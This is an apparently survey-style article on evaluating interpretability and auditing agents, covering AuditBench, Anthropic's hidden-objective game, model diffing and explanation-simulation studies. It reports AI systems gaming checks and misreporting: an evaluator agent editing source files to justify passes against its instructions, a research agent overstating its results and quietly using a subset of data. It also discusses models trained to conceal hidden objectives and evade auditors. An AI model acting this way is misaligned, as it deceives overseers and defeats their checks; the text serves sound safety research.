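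An agent could use shortcuts to score well on these formulas. Rank can go up to 200, so a latent that responds strongly to every text can beat the expert's. If such a latent always ranks first and the expert's ranks fifth on average, it scores 167 on rank. Even with zero on the other two scores, its overall score would be 56, higher than three of the ten agents tested. The steering score also doesn't measure damage to the text. On the real-estate task, Kimi K3 chose a latent that steered more strongly than the one its rivals chose, but the share of broken outputs rose from 32.5% to 52.5%.

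### Checking the work behind the claim

A final answer can be right by luck or from memory, so an evaluator can also examine the work behind it. Bai, Holtzman and Tan (2025), in *MechEvalAgent*, propose that research agents hand over their plans, code, a guide to the code and a report. These should include the agent's detours, which show whether it revised its ideas when the evidence changed. The MechEvalAgent evaluator, which Bai and colleagues later applied to 30 projects, checks whether the conclusions follow from the results, repeats the experiments without seeing the report, and tests the findings on new data or another model.

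In one project, an agent studying the Mary and John task wrote that its result "strongly supports" its hypothesis. The code showed that its circuit recovered −4.2% of the model's preference for the right name, so the circuit slightly favoured the wrong name. In another project, the report gave a correlation of 0.66, but a rerun gave 0.72. The original agent had used only the first 20 examples without saying so, which made the result look worse. A reader could not have noticed this from the report alone.

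Human experts found 87 failures in the 30 projects. MechEvalAgent found 67 of these and 51 others. It agreed with the experts on more than 80% of checks, but only about 45% when it could not run the code. The experts were three of the paper's authors, and each project had only one expert reviewer, so the agreement is not fully independent. MechEvalAgent usually took less than half an hour on an agent's project, while the human reviews averaged 2.2 hours, so it could conceivably check every project in a large search.

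The evaluator also needs monitoring. In early runs, it sometimes edited a project's source files to justify a pass, although its instructions forbade this. The team restricted its access to the files and tracked every change.

Bai and colleagues say that failing these checks points to something concrete to fix, but passing them does not guarantee good research. The checks are therefore more useful for rejecting bad work than for ranking good work. For example, a project could report that a circuit containing 99% of a model is highly faithful. Its code would run, its result would replicate, and the finding would probably hold for other models.

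## Does winning an auditing game show that the auditor understood the model?

An investigator can win an auditing game without knowing anything about the model's internals. In the game, one team trains a model to have a hidden behaviour, and a second team investigates the model without being told what the behaviour is. The second team wins if its report names the behaviour. Researchers know the correct answer because they planted it, whereas published explanations are an unreliable answer key because the experts may be wrong. A language model can check the report, so researchers can run the game thousands of times. These features make a win look like the outcome reward that interpretability lacks.

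### Four human teams

Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025) describes a game in which investigators had to find a model's hidden objective. Developers train chatbots partly with a reward model, a second AI that scores answers the way human raters would. The researchers invented 52 errors that reward models might make, such as giving high scores to any recipe that contains chocolate. They trained Claude 3.5 Haiku on documents that presented these errors as established fact, then trained it to exploit 47 of them. The model also exploited errors it had not been trained to exploit. The only thing these behaviours have in common is that reward models supposedly score them highly, so the researchers concluded that the model had a general objective of getting high scores. At first its answers readily revealed this objective, so they also trained it to conceal its reasons.

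Four teams then investigated the model, and three of them could also search its training data. After a period of open investigation, each team received one of the odd behaviours, then had to explain its cause and list the other behaviours with the same cause.

The three teams with access to the training data all used it to win, and the team without access failed. Once a team had found the few documents about reward model errors, it could read the list of errors there or ask the model about the subject.

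Interpretability did help the fastest team, where one researcher found the documents in 90 minutes. The team gave the model the prompt "The assistant is an AI model with potentially concerning behaviors" and looked through the active SAE latents until it found one that responded to texts about reward model errors. Anthropic later found the same documents without using the model's activations, by entering the same sentence into a semantic search, which ranks documents by similarity of meaning.

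The SAE did better when a team started from an odd behaviour. When the model put chocolate in an omelette, for example, a semantic search for the recipe returned only other recipes. The latents active while the model wrote the recipe included some related to reward model errors, and switching these on and off showed that they caused the model to add chocolate. This counts as understanding by the working standard because it predicts the effect of an intervention. But teams got no extra credit for it, and they could win by reading the list of errors without examining the model's activations.

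Four teams are too few to compare methods, and Anthropic advises against drawing strong conclusions from who won. It also notes that a real misaligned model may have no small set of documents that explains what is wrong with it.

### AI agents in the same game

In July 2025, Anthropic gave this game to an AI agent with chat, data search and interpretability tools. The agent won 13% of its runs. It tended to stick with its first hypotheses, so the researchers ran many agents in parallel and used another loop to pool their findings, which raised the win rate to 42%.

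Some of that gain may come from having more attempts. If each run has a 13% chance of winning, four independent runs will include at least one win 43% of the time (1 − 0.87⁴). Pooling is still useful for picking out the right finding from the wrong ones. The researchers also used this game while developing the agent, so the win rates may be higher than they would be in a new game.

*Natural Language Autoencoders* (Fraser-Taliente et al., Anthropic, 2026) tested whether an agent could win without the training data. Earlier agents had succeeded with an SAE trained on the planted documents but failed with one trained on other text. The team therefore trained both an SAE and a natural language autoencoder, which describes activations in words, on generic text. Without the training data, agents with the natural language autoencoder won 12% to 15% of the time, while agents with other tools won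 less than 3%.

In a typical win, the agent got the model to add chocolate to a recipe and then read descriptions of the model's activations, including some of the behaviour as a known reward model bias. The SAE had latents for individual errors, such as the one about chocolate, but none for the general idea of a reward model bias. The agent's wins are better evidence of access to the model's internal knowledge than the human teams' wins were. But the autoencoder that wrote the descriptions began as a copy of the audited model, so it already contained that knowledge in some form.

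The team used Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the auditor because that model did not know about the original game. An agent that had read about the game could have named the hidden objective after seeing a single recipe for a chocolate omelette.

### AuditBench

An agent trained on one game could memorise the answer. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) provides 56 models with 14 behaviours between them. One model flatters every user, another subtly favours Russia's interests in policy discussions, and another gives only positive feedback to people who work at Anthropic. All are versions of Llama 3.3 70B that play a fictional assistant called PRISM-4.

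Sheshadri and colleagues planted each behaviour in two ways, by training models on conversations that demonstrate it or on documents that describe it. They report that, when asked, the models trained on documents confessed at a rate of about 51%, compared with 9% for those trained on conversations. They then trained the models not to confess, again in two ways. One method had the models imitate answers that reveal nothing, and the other also penalised confessions. These combinations give four models per behaviour.

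The investigator is an agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5. It can always chat with the model it is investigating, and 12 further configurations each add one tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, the agent narrows its findings to at most ten predictions. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which is instructed to reject vague answers, then judges whether any prediction strongly implies the planted behaviour. The agent investigates every model 16 times in each configuration.

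Three of the black-box tools change how the agent obtains text from the model. With text completion, the model continues raw text, such as a letter that begins "Dear", outside the chat format. With user sampling, the model writes the user's next message instead of its own. With prefilling, the agent writes the first words of the model's answer. In the scaffolded version of each tool, a second language model writes 20 or 100 varied prompts, and the agent receives all the results at once.

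| Tool added to chat | Success rate (%) |
|---|---|
| Scaffolded text completion | 58.0 |
| Scaffolded user sampling | 53.2 |
| Scaffolded prefilling | 51.6 |
| None | 35.5 |
| The same three tools without scaffolding | 34.5 to 35.0 |
| Reports from Petri, another auditing agent | 30.9 |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3 |

The scaffolded black-box tools did best overall, although their advantage depended heavily on how the team had planted the behaviour. The five white-box tools, which included SAEs and steering, helped only on some models. On the easiest group of models, they raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On those trained with penalties for confessing, the agent did slightly worse with them than with chat alone.

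A newer white-box tool did better. In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) planted known behaviours in hundreds of models and trained one small set of added weights that makes such models describe their own behaviour. With these weights attached to the AuditBench models, the agent succeeded 59% of the time, compared with 53% for the next best tool. The lead may be smaller than this, because the best black-box tool scores 58.0% in the revised version of the benchmark.

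### Evidence that agents fail to use

Sheshadri and colleagues also tested the tools without the agent. They showed each tool's output to a judge that knew the planted behaviour and asked whether the output would point an investigator towards it. Some tools produced good evidence by this test but did not help the agent, which the team calls the tool-to-agent gap.

One reason is that agents often don't use the tools they are given. In two thirds of the runs that offered plain text completion, the agent never used it. On behaviours that agents reliably found with the scaffolded version of this tool, agents with the plain version succeeded only about 15% of the time. The scaffolding helped because it automatically tried many different prompts, which agents rarely did themselves.

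Other tools distracted the agent. Steering a model towards honesty often made it report faults it did not have, and the agent spent its time investigating them. Agents that read Petri's reports questioned the model about a third as often as agents that could only chat with it. Half of the agents with reports used their questions to test ideas from the reports, such as self-preservation.

Agents also misread good evidence. One planted behaviour is faking solutions to impossible programming problems by hard-coding the expected test outputs. On a model with this behaviour, the SAE showed latents for the format of competitive programming problems. The agents then asked the model general questions about puzzles and code but never gave it an impossible problem.

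An agent can also lose evidence when it summarises its own work. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) ran a game with three models trained to sabotage Anthropic and two harmless ones. An auditing agent held about 2,100 conversations with the models. It almost always flagged the sabotage in its notes on individual conversations, but its overall reports and average scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs. A human who read the most suspicious conversations identified all five models correctly within two hours.

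This gap makes it harder to use auditing games to reward agents that build interpretability tools. A good tool can earn a low score because the investigator ignores it. Scoring the tool's output directly avoids that problem, but a judge that knows the answer may recognise a clue that no investigator would notice. On one model with a hidden bias against AI regulation, the SAE did lead the agent to the answer, raising its wins from 1 of 16 runs to 8. Two of the scaffolded black-box tools raised them to 15, so a reward for wins would still favour those tools over the SAE.

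### Winning by guessing

If an evaluator plants one of 14 known behaviours at random and allows three guesses, an agent that names three different behaviours without looking at the model wins 21% of the time. With ten guesses, as in AuditBench, it would win 71% of the time, more often than an agent with any of the tools above.

The agents in AuditBench did not have a list of the behaviours, so 71% is not the baseline for their scores. But an agent trained by reinforcement learning on these models would gradually learn the list. Each win would reward both the winning prediction and the investigation that led to it, and repeating ten successful predictions is much easier to learn than investigating well.

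An auditor without a list can also guess correctly from common suspicions about AI. Prasanna, Tay and Westover (2026), in *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities*, trained new models to imitate AuditBench models and found that the copies confessed more readily. As a control, they also copied a model with nothing planted in it. When pressed to name a hidden goal, this copy often invented one about keeping users engaged or promoting its developer. Up to 16.5% of its answers counted as confessions to seeking emotional attachment, and up to 16.5% to self-promotion, which are two of the 14 behaviours planted in AuditBench models. The rate for the other 12 never exceeded 1.5%.

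If an investigator believed such answers, it would sometimes win on models that have one of these two behaviours, but it would also accuse harmless models of having them. Repeated questioning reduces this problem, because copies of the models with those behaviours confessed in at least 97% of their answers.

AuditBench does not penalise false accusations. The agent knows from its instructions that every model has a planted behaviour. It is also encouraged to submit close to ten predictions if the evidence supports that many, and nine wrong ones would not lower its score. Treutlein and colleagues made their game more realistic by including harmless models. Their human auditor gave each harmless model a less than 50% chance of being a saboteur, compared with more than 97% for the real saboteurs.

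A control agent that submits ten predictions without any access to the model would show how much guessing contributes, but none of AuditBench's 13 configurations includes one. The 35.5% success rate for chat alone therefore combines what the agent learned from the conversation with what it would have guessed anyway. Vague guesses should fail because the judge requires a specific behaviour, but flattery and self-promotion are specific enough, and many people would guess them.

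*Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) offers another kind of evidence by measuring how quickly a model learns a behaviour when training can change only a fraction of its parameters. Fast learning suggests that the model already had the behaviour. This test could help an agent choose among its guesses, but the agent would first have to come up with a behaviour to test.

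### What the winner knows

A win shows that at least one of the agent's statements about the model's behaviour is true, or close enough to satisfy the judge, but that statement may be too crude to predict much. Shenoy and colleagues also tested their method on nine models that comply with harmful requests written in a cipher but behave normally in response to plain text. The method succeeded 57.8% of the time by reporting, in effect, that the model no longer refuses harmful requests, but it never mentioned the cipher. A reader who relied on that report would wrongly expect the model to comply with harmful requests in plain text.

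A list of true statements can also miss what connects them. On a copy of Anthropic's reward model game, the adapter got the model to report 16 of its 52 odd behaviours, compared with 2 without it, but the model never reported that it was trying to get high scores. Knowing that objective would let someone predict how the model would respond to a reward model error that researchers had just invented, while knowing only the 16 behaviours would not let them predict the other 36.

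The human teams that won Anthropic's game understood something important about the model by the working standard, even though they learned it from documents, because they could predict the model's behaviour in new cases. They had not shown that they could do the same for a model without such documents, or that they could say which parts of the network produced the behaviour. Winning in AuditBench requires less, since one correctly described behaviour is enough.

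The answer key can also be incomplete. When Sheshadri and colleagues checked their agents' transcripts, they found a fault they had not planted. Some models continued past the end of their answer and wrote the user's next message. This happened in 20.3% of the transcripts sampled. The team traced it to an error in the training data, corrected the error and retrained the affected models. An agent that reported this fault would have received no credit, because the judge checked only for the planted behaviour.

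The games are still useful, because the purpose of an audit is to find hidden behaviour, and an auditor who finds it by chatting with the model has succeeded. In the sabotage game, the human auditor would have tried to block the release of all three saboteurs, which requires convincing examples of sabotage but not an explanation of how it works. A developer who wants an agent to do audits has good reason to reward wins, provided that the agent also faces harmless models and behaviours it has not seen in training.

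The same reward would train an interpretability agent poorly. The agent would learn to prefer chat and text completion whenever they led to more wins, and to stop investigating once it had a sentence the judge would accept. The reward would also do little to help the developer repair the model. Training against confession made the AuditBench models much less likely to admit their behaviours, but the behaviours remained. A developer who retrained a faulty model until auditing agents stopped winning could likewise hide the fault without removing it, and could not tell this from a real repair by looking at the agents' win rate.

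## Can planted behaviours be found from traces of how they were planted?

Researchers usually plant a hidden behaviour by briefly training a finished model on data mostly about that behaviour. This is called narrow finetuning, and it can leave traces in the model besides the behaviour itself. An auditor who can read those traces may be able to name the behaviour without seeing it, and a reward for winning auditing games would encourage an agent to learn to do this.

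### Why narrow training leaves a trace

Ordinary training data covers so many subjects that always favouring one of them would make a model's predictions worse. But if every document is about baking cakes, favouring baking always helps, and nothing in the data trains the model not to do so elsewhere. *Narrow Finetuning is Different* (Cloud and Slocum, 2025) describes models that Slocum had trained to believe false facts, to serve as test cases for auditors. The models sometimes mentioned these facts in conversations barely related to them. When colleagues translated the models' intermediate activations into words, the facts appeared in the translations before anyone had asked about them.

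A small calculation shows how one change to the weights can affect every input. Suppose that training changes a weight matrix *W* by a matrix of rank one, the simplest kind of change:

*ΔW = σuvᵀ*

Here *u* and *v* are directions and *σ* is the strength of the change. For an input *x*, the output then moves by

*ΔWx = σ(v·x)u*

The output always moves along *u*, and the input affects only how far. If *σ* is 2 and *v·x* is 0.5, 0.3 and 0.4 on three unrelated texts, the shifts are 1.0, 0.6 and 0.8, and their average is 0.8. Averaging over thousands of texts cancels most differences that vary from text to text but leaves the shift along *u*.

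### Reading the trace from activations

In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) looked for such a shift. They ran a finetuned model and its original on the same 10,000 random texts and averaged the difference between their middle-layer activations at each of the first five tokens. They then had the model translate each average difference into words, and used the same differences to steer the finetuned model.

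One of their models had acquired a preference for cats from training on lists of numbers. The model's average difference translated into words such as "cat", "tiger" and "kitty". When the team steered the model with this difference and asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, the response mentioned cats.

The team studied 33 finetuned models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, including 20 that had learned false facts from synthetic documents. An interpretability agent built on GPT-5 received the translated words and the steered answers, and in some runs could also send prompts to both versions of the model. A comparison agent could only send prompts to the two versions. A grader scored each agent's description of the finetuning from 1 to 5. A score of 2 generally meant the agent had identified the broad topic, and higher scores required specific details.

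| Agent | Prompts allowed | Models with a mark of 2 or more (%) | Models with a mark of 4 or more (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| With activation differences | 5 | 91 | 30 |
| With activation differences | 0 | 82 | 24 |
| Chat only | 50 | 39 | 1 |

The agent with the differences did better without asking any questions than the chat agent did with 50. But a mark of 2 is a low standard. An agent that knows only that a model's training was about baking doesn't know that the model believes false things about baking, so it can predict little about the model's answers.

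*Reading the Finetuning Prior* (2026) gets more detail with less access. It compares the two models' output probabilities and exaggerates the difference as the model writes, which recovers planted facts word for word, including specific numbers. The recovered text also included a character unrelated to the planted facts, whom a language model had added to the story around them when it wrote the training documents. The method therefore recovered content from those documents whether or not that content affected the model's behaviour.

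Minder and colleagues suspected overfitting and tested for it. In three models, they replaced the part of the activation that lay along the average difference with its value in the original model. All three became worse at predicting the finetuning documents, and two became better at predicting ordinary text. The third model's result on ordinary text was hard to interpret because almost any such replacement disrupted that model. The average difference therefore helps a model predict the finetuning documents, and at least sometimes makes it worse at predicting other text.

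Ordinary chat training, which turns a text predictor into an assistant, left little or no readable trace. The team also compared some models with planted behaviours to versions from before chat training, so the difference included everything chat training had changed. The agent identified the planted topic about as well as in the earlier comparisons.

Adding ordinary text to the finetuning data weakened the trace. With 40,000 planting documents, adding 4,000 ordinary texts reduced it substantially, and with 40,000 ordinary texts no agent averaged a mark above 2. In one small Llama model, though, the planted beliefs also became weaker, so the trace may have weakened partly because the behaviour did.

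### Reading the trace from weights

The weights can give away a behaviour too. Naphade, Ramanathan and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing*, start from the fact that any weight change is a sum of rank-one pieces:

*ΔW = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …*

Singular value decomposition, a standard procedure, finds these pieces and orders them from strongest to weakest. The method is to keep only the strongest piece of each weight change and ask the resulting model about its unusual habits.

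The post *SVD on Weight Differences for Model Auditing* explains why this might work. In an AuditBench model that had learned its behaviour from documents, most of the weight changes had a stable rank between 1 and 2. Stable rank is the sum of the pieces' squared strengths divided by the largest squared strength. For two pieces with strengths 3 and 1, it is (9 + 1)/9, or about 1.1, and a value this close to 1 means that one piece accounts for nearly all of the change. The post's hypothesis is that the strongest piece holds the planted behaviour and the weaker ones hold the training not to confess. If so, discarding the weaker pieces would leave a model that still has the behaviour but no longer hides it.

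For example, when asked to confess a quirk, the full version of the AuditBench model that favours Anthropic's staff answered that it sometimes hedges too much. The version with only the strongest pieces answered that it might be too agreeable with users who have certain professional affiliations.

An investigator built on GPT-5 read the answers to 15 such questions and made ten guesses. It succeeded on 85% to 98% of attempts with models trained on documents, but only 18% to 38% with models trained on conversations. Truncation can at best undo the training against confession, and the models trained on conversations seldom confessed even before that training.

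The overall success rate was higher than that of any tool in the original benchmark, but the comparison is uneven because AuditBench's own investigator was a weaker model and had no access to the original model. The way the benchmark was built may also have helped. Sheshadri and colleagues trained each behaviour into one adapter, a small set of added weights, then trained the concealment into a second and summed the two. If a behaviour and its concealment developed together, they might be harder to separate.

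The method also did badly on a model with many planted habits, from a version of Anthropic's game about reward model errors. With one piece per weight change, the investigator identified none of the 52 errors. With three pieces, it identified three errors and began to suspect that reward models were involved. It is still unknown whether the method works when training changes all of a model's weights instead of a small adapter.

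Naphade and colleagues matched these results with a black-box method that amplifies differences in output probabilities. The method can use a model with a safety prompt as the reference when the original model is unavailable. Methods that read the weights may depend more on having the original. *Watch the Weights* (2025) reports perfect detection of backdoors (behaviours set off by a secret trigger) in five models from the differences between the finetuned and original weights. With the finetuned weights alone, detection was still perfect for two of the models but no better than chance for another.

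### Documents, conversations and other ways of planting

In AuditBench, how a behaviour was planted affected the results with every kind of tool. Averaged over the tools, agents succeeded 51.3% of the time on the easiest group of models, which were trained on documents and then trained to imitate unrevealing answers. They succeeded 22.2% of the time on the hardest group, which were trained on conversations and penalised for confessing. On that group, agents did worse with nine of the 12 added tools than with chat alone, and no tool raised the success rate by more than 2.1 percentage points.

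The best black-box tools also seem to rely on traces of training. Scaffolded text completion succeeded on 86.6% and 82.6% of attempts with the two groups trained on documents, since those models had been trained to continue documents. On the model that favours Anthropic's staff, the user-sampling tool produced messages from people who said they worked at Anthropic, because the training conversations had contained such users. These messages gave the agent the answer in 14 of 16 runs on a model trained on conversations.

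Willingness to confess does not explain the gap. Sheshadri and colleagues found that, after training with penalties, models confessed on about 2% of prompts if they had learned from documents and about 1% if they had learned from conversations. The amount of data or the presence of ordinary chats, rather than the format, could account for some of the gap. The document sets contained 40,000 texts each, while the conversation sets contained 6,000, half of them ordinary chats.

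Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues made a fairer comparison in *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026). They planted three harmless behaviours in small models: false beliefs about cake baking, a preference for Italian food, and a habit of mentioning submarines in military contexts. They used seven training methods and adjusted each one until the models showed the behaviour about equally often.

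The most realistic method of planting a behaviour was to change part of the data in a model's original preference training, where it learns to favour one answer over another. The model then learned the behaviour along with everything else. The team also made distilled copies by training a fresh model from another family to imitate a planted model's answers. They then tested the models with activation oracles, which are language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations.

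| How the model acquired the behaviour | Oracle's success rate (%) |
|---|---|
| Any of the seven methods, on average | 41.1 |
| During its original preference training | 10.8 |
| By imitating a model trained on conversations | 28.9 |
| By imitating a model trained on documents | 21.7 |
| By imitating a model trained on preferences | 5.6 |

Equally strong behaviours can therefore be easy or hard to find, depending on how the models learned them. The copies may be harder to read because they learned from another model's ordinary-sounding answers rather than from artificial documents.

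Mixing in an equal amount of unrelated data hid planted behaviours less reliably than Minder and colleagues had found. In eight comparisons, it made the oracle's task harder twice, easier twice, and left it about the same four times. No training method consistently produced the easiest models to read across behaviours and model families, so a tool's score on one kind of planted model is a poor guide to its score on another.

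### What makes a planted model realistic?

In *How to Train Your Model Organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) argue that a planted model should resemble the original in everything except the planted behaviour. They check the planted model's general knowledge, the quality of its conversation, whether a judge can tell its written reasoning from the original's, and whether the average difference between the two models' activations reveals what the planted model learned.

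They planted biases in a medical question-answering model, such as diagnosing rheumatoid arthritis more readily in women. The activation differences revealed almost nothing about these biases, even when no unrelated data was mixed into the training, so planted behaviours do not always leave a readable trace. The team did not establish why the trace was missing, but the training data may explain it. There were only about 2,000 examples for each bias, the model learned only which answer to choose, and a quarter of the examples omitted the patient trait and kept the original answer. Minder and colleagues had found that using fewer examples weakens the trace.

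Adding general chat data made these medical models less realistic in another way, because their written reasoning picked up the style of that data. They used bullet lists in 11.1% of cases, compared with 1.5% for the original model. Shrinking the whole weight change after training worked better. In one model, keeping 80% of the change left the bias about as frequent and brought the model closer to the original on other measures.

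A more realistic model can be easier to audit. Wang and colleagues examined 19 models from *The Model Organism Lottery* and found that those that had kept more general knowledge were easier to read with a tool that translates activations into words (a correlation of 0.76). Careless training can either leave a trace that reveals the behaviour or damage the model enough to obscure it. Wang and colleagues also warn that their checks are proxies, which someone could over-optimise.

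### Comparing versions of real models

Comparing a model with an earlier version is also useful outside these games. Developers keep old versions and need to know what a round of training changed. Some companies also let customers finetune models on narrow data, and strangers upload adapters that may contain something malicious. In such cases, an auditor should look for the trace of narrow training.

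Google DeepMind's *Building and Evaluating Model Diffing Agents* describes agents that send the same prompts to two models and look for consistent differences. The agents found that Gemini 2.5 Pro often added suicide helplines when it refused requests for help with violence, even if nobody had mentioned self-harm, while Gemini 3 Pro did not. They also found that Gemini 3 Flash kept naming the heroes of its stories "Elias Thorne", while Gemini 2.5 Flash used various names. When the two models were identical, the agents seldom reported a difference.

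The same method failed on a version of Gemma that researchers had trained to assume its user is a woman. The agents correctly noticed that the model wrote shorter answers with less formatting and was less likely to say that it was an AI, but they never found the assumption about gender. Google DeepMind attributes the failure to the model, whose side effects were more conspicuous than its intended behaviour.

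These agents needed only the models' outputs. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (2026) likewise found that having a language model compare outputs worked about as well as a method based on SAEs. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) uses crosscoders, which are related to SAEs, to compare the internals of models with different designs. It recommends the method as a first step, with findings that other methods must then confirm.

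Comparing two versions of a model cannot reveal a fault that both share, because subtracting one from the other removes it. The method in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* needs no earlier version, and it has been applied to faults that nobody planted, such as Gemma 3's tendency to express distress after several turns of conversation. Training only 15% to 25% of an adapter's parameters on examples of distress made Gemma express about as much distress as training the whole adapter did. This was not true of two models without the tendency.

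Another fault is that a Qwen model sometimes claims to have run code it has not run. Training 5% of the adapter brought out 64% as much of this behaviour as training all of it. For angry outbursts and recommending hard drugs, which an extensive search had never found in the model, the figure was 0%. The method has not yet been compared with rival methods in a realistic audit.

### What an agent would learn from these games

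An agent trained on AuditBench with access to the original model could win most games on the half of the models that learned from documents by keeping the strongest piece of each weight change and asking for a confession. The same routine would probably fail on a fault that arose during normal training, because the weight difference would combine the effects of thousands of things the model learned. Both predictions are inferences from how fixed tools performed, since these studies did not train agents on the games. Withholding the original model would not remove the problem, because text completion can still elicit the documents used to plant the behaviour.

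Adding harmless models to the games discourages false accusations, but models that haven't been finetuned would create a new shortcut. An agent could learn that short, unformatted answers are a sign of finetuning. To prevent this, the harmless models would need equally narrow training on harmless material.

An experiment could separate reading traces from finding behaviours by varying the two independently. After training on standard planted models, the agent would face four kinds of test model:

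| Test model | Agent that only reads traces | Agent that finds behaviours |
|---|---|---|
| Standard planted model | Names the behaviour | Names the behaviour |
| Distilled copy with the same behaviour | Misses it | Names the behaviour |
| Decoy trained on documents about the behaviour, without acquiring it | Makes a false accusation | Reports nothing |
| Model with a known fault from ordinary training | Misses it | Names the fault |

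*The Model Organism Lottery* already provides distilled copies. To make a decoy, researchers could write documents that attribute the behaviour to another assistant, then check that the model had not picked up the behaviour. The last row needs faults that the agent could not have read about. Researchers would also have to match how often the models show each behaviour, and run every test with and without an earlier version of the model.

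A lower win rate on the distilled copies would be ambiguous, since the copies might be harder to investigate. The decoys give clearer evidence. They do not have the behaviour, so an agent that accuses them more often than it accuses other harmless models is probably responding to the documents.

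## Do explanations help people predict what a model will do?

An agent that wins an auditing game by reading training traces may still be unable to predict the model's answers. A more direct test, suggested by the working standard, is to give the agent's explanation to a reader and check whether they predict the model's answers better than someone without it.

### Forward and counterfactual simulation

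*Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) proposed two tests of this kind. If the model diagnoses heart disease, a person doing forward simulation reads a patient's record and an explanation, then predicts the model's diagnosis, whether or not it is correct. In counterfactual simulation, the person also sees the diagnosis and has to work out what change to the record would reverse it.

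Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, made the counterfactual test easier to run with many people. In their version, a person sees an edited record and predicts the new diagnosis. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) defines the test the same way. *Rules or Weights?* (2026) stays closer to the original test and has people adjust one attribute as little as possible.

In either test, the reward can be the measure that Barez and colleagues proposed, accuracy with the explanation (*A₁*) minus accuracy without it (*A₀*), or a normalised version of it:

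*gain = A₁ − A₀*

*normalised gain = (A₁ − A₀) / (1 − A₀)*

If readers predict 70% of the answers without the explanation and 82% with it, the gain is 12 points. The largest possible gain was 30 points, so the normalised gain is 12/30, or 0.4. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, use the normalised gain because readers who already do well have little room to improve. This measure becomes erratic when the baseline accuracy, *A₀*, is close to 1. At a baseline of 96%, two more correct answers in a hundred produce a normalised gain of 0.5.

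### Early experiments with people

Hase and Bansal tested five explanation methods on two small models. One classified film reviews as positive or negative, and the other predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. In the forward test, students studied 16 examples with the model's outputs and predicted its outputs on new inputs. They then studied the same examples with explanations and predicted again. In all, 32 students made 2,166 predictions.

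Without explanations, participants predicted the model's output correctly about 63% of the time on reviews and 71% on incomes. A method called LIME, which lists the most influential attributes with estimated weights, raised accuracy on incomes by 11 points. Another method, which shows a similar example that the model has learned to compare inputs with, raised accuracy on counterfactual tests by 10 points. No other improvement was statistically significant. Chance alone would produce about one significant result in the paper's 20 comparisons. But the margins of error were 8 to 13 points, so some of the other methods may have helped too.

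In one failure, the model rated a review of a "bittersweet" film as positive, and one explanation method gave only that word as the reason. The edited review replaced the word with "teary", so the explanation no longer applied and readers could not tell whether the rating would change. Only 7 of 13 predictions on this review were correct.

Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, recruited 1,150 people for a larger study of heatmaps, which highlight the parts of an image that influenced a model. Each person saw training images under one condition only, then predicted the model's output on new images without heatmaps. One group saw heatmaps unrelated to the model, to check whether having something to look at made people try harder. The table divides each group's accuracy by the accuracy of people who saw no heatmaps.

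| Task | Unrelated heatmaps | Saliency | Grad-CAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Husky or wolf | 0.95 | 1.06 | 1.34 |
| Two families of leaves | 1.02 | 1.13 | 1.10 |
| Two species of fox | 0.94 | 1.00 | 0.90 |

Of six methods, Grad-CAM helped people most on huskies and wolves, where the model had learned to use the background instead of the animal. Saliency was among the worst there but did as well as any on leaves. None of the methods helped on foxes. Colin and colleagues suspect that this is because heatmaps show which parts of the image the model uses but not which features it detects there, which is of little use when the two animals have similar ears and snouts. They also found that a standard automatic score, which measures how much deleting the highlighted pixels changes the model's output, did not predict which heatmaps would help people.

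*Do Models Explain Themselves?* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) tested whether people can predict a language model's answers from its explanations. In one example, GPT-4 said that it is hard to get a BLT in Casablanca because pork is uncommon in Morocco. A reader of that explanation would expect GPT-4 to say the same about pork belly, but it said that pork belly was not hard to find. On yes-or-no questions like these, when people inferred an answer from an explanation by GPT-3.5 or GPT-4, it matched the model's actual answer about 80% of the time. Since no group made predictions without explanations, this figure does not show how much the explanations helped.

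### Recent experiments with people

In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026), 28 volunteers predicted GPT-4's answers to follow-up questions, first without its explanations and then with them. Accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, a normalised gain of 0.05. Each figure is based on 700 predictions, so the increase could easily be due to chance. The volunteers' confidence rose much more, from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale.

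GPT-4 is an old model, and newer ones may give better explanations. Mayne and colleagues found normalised gains of 0.11 to 0.37 for 18 more recent models, but the readers were language models rather than people. The task also matters. *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks* (2025) reports that explanations gave a reliable picture of how models summarise news but not of how they give medical suggestions.

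*Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (Baer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested how accurate an explanation has to be to help people, using 200 participants and a simulated AI whose rule the researchers had chosen. The AI sorted wavy curves by whether a certain stretch contained a peak or a valley. A heatmap marked that stretch, but for some groups the researchers shifted it partly off target. After 20 practice rounds with feedback, each person made 20 predictions. The researchers also asked people to describe the AI's rule.

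| Overlap of heatmap with the right stretch | Accuracy (%) | People who described the right rule |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0 | 14 of 51 |
| 85% | 62.5 | 17 of 51 |
| 70% | 54.4 | 4 of 50 |
| 55% | 52.5 | 2 of 48 |

Raising the explanations' accuracy from 55% to 70%, where guessing would give 50%, made no meaningful difference to people's predictions. An agent that improved a poor explanation by this much would therefore get almost no extra reward. Even with perfect heatmaps, some people predicted very well while others stayed near chance, so the score depends on who reads the explanation as well as on its quality.

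### How to score well without explaining the model

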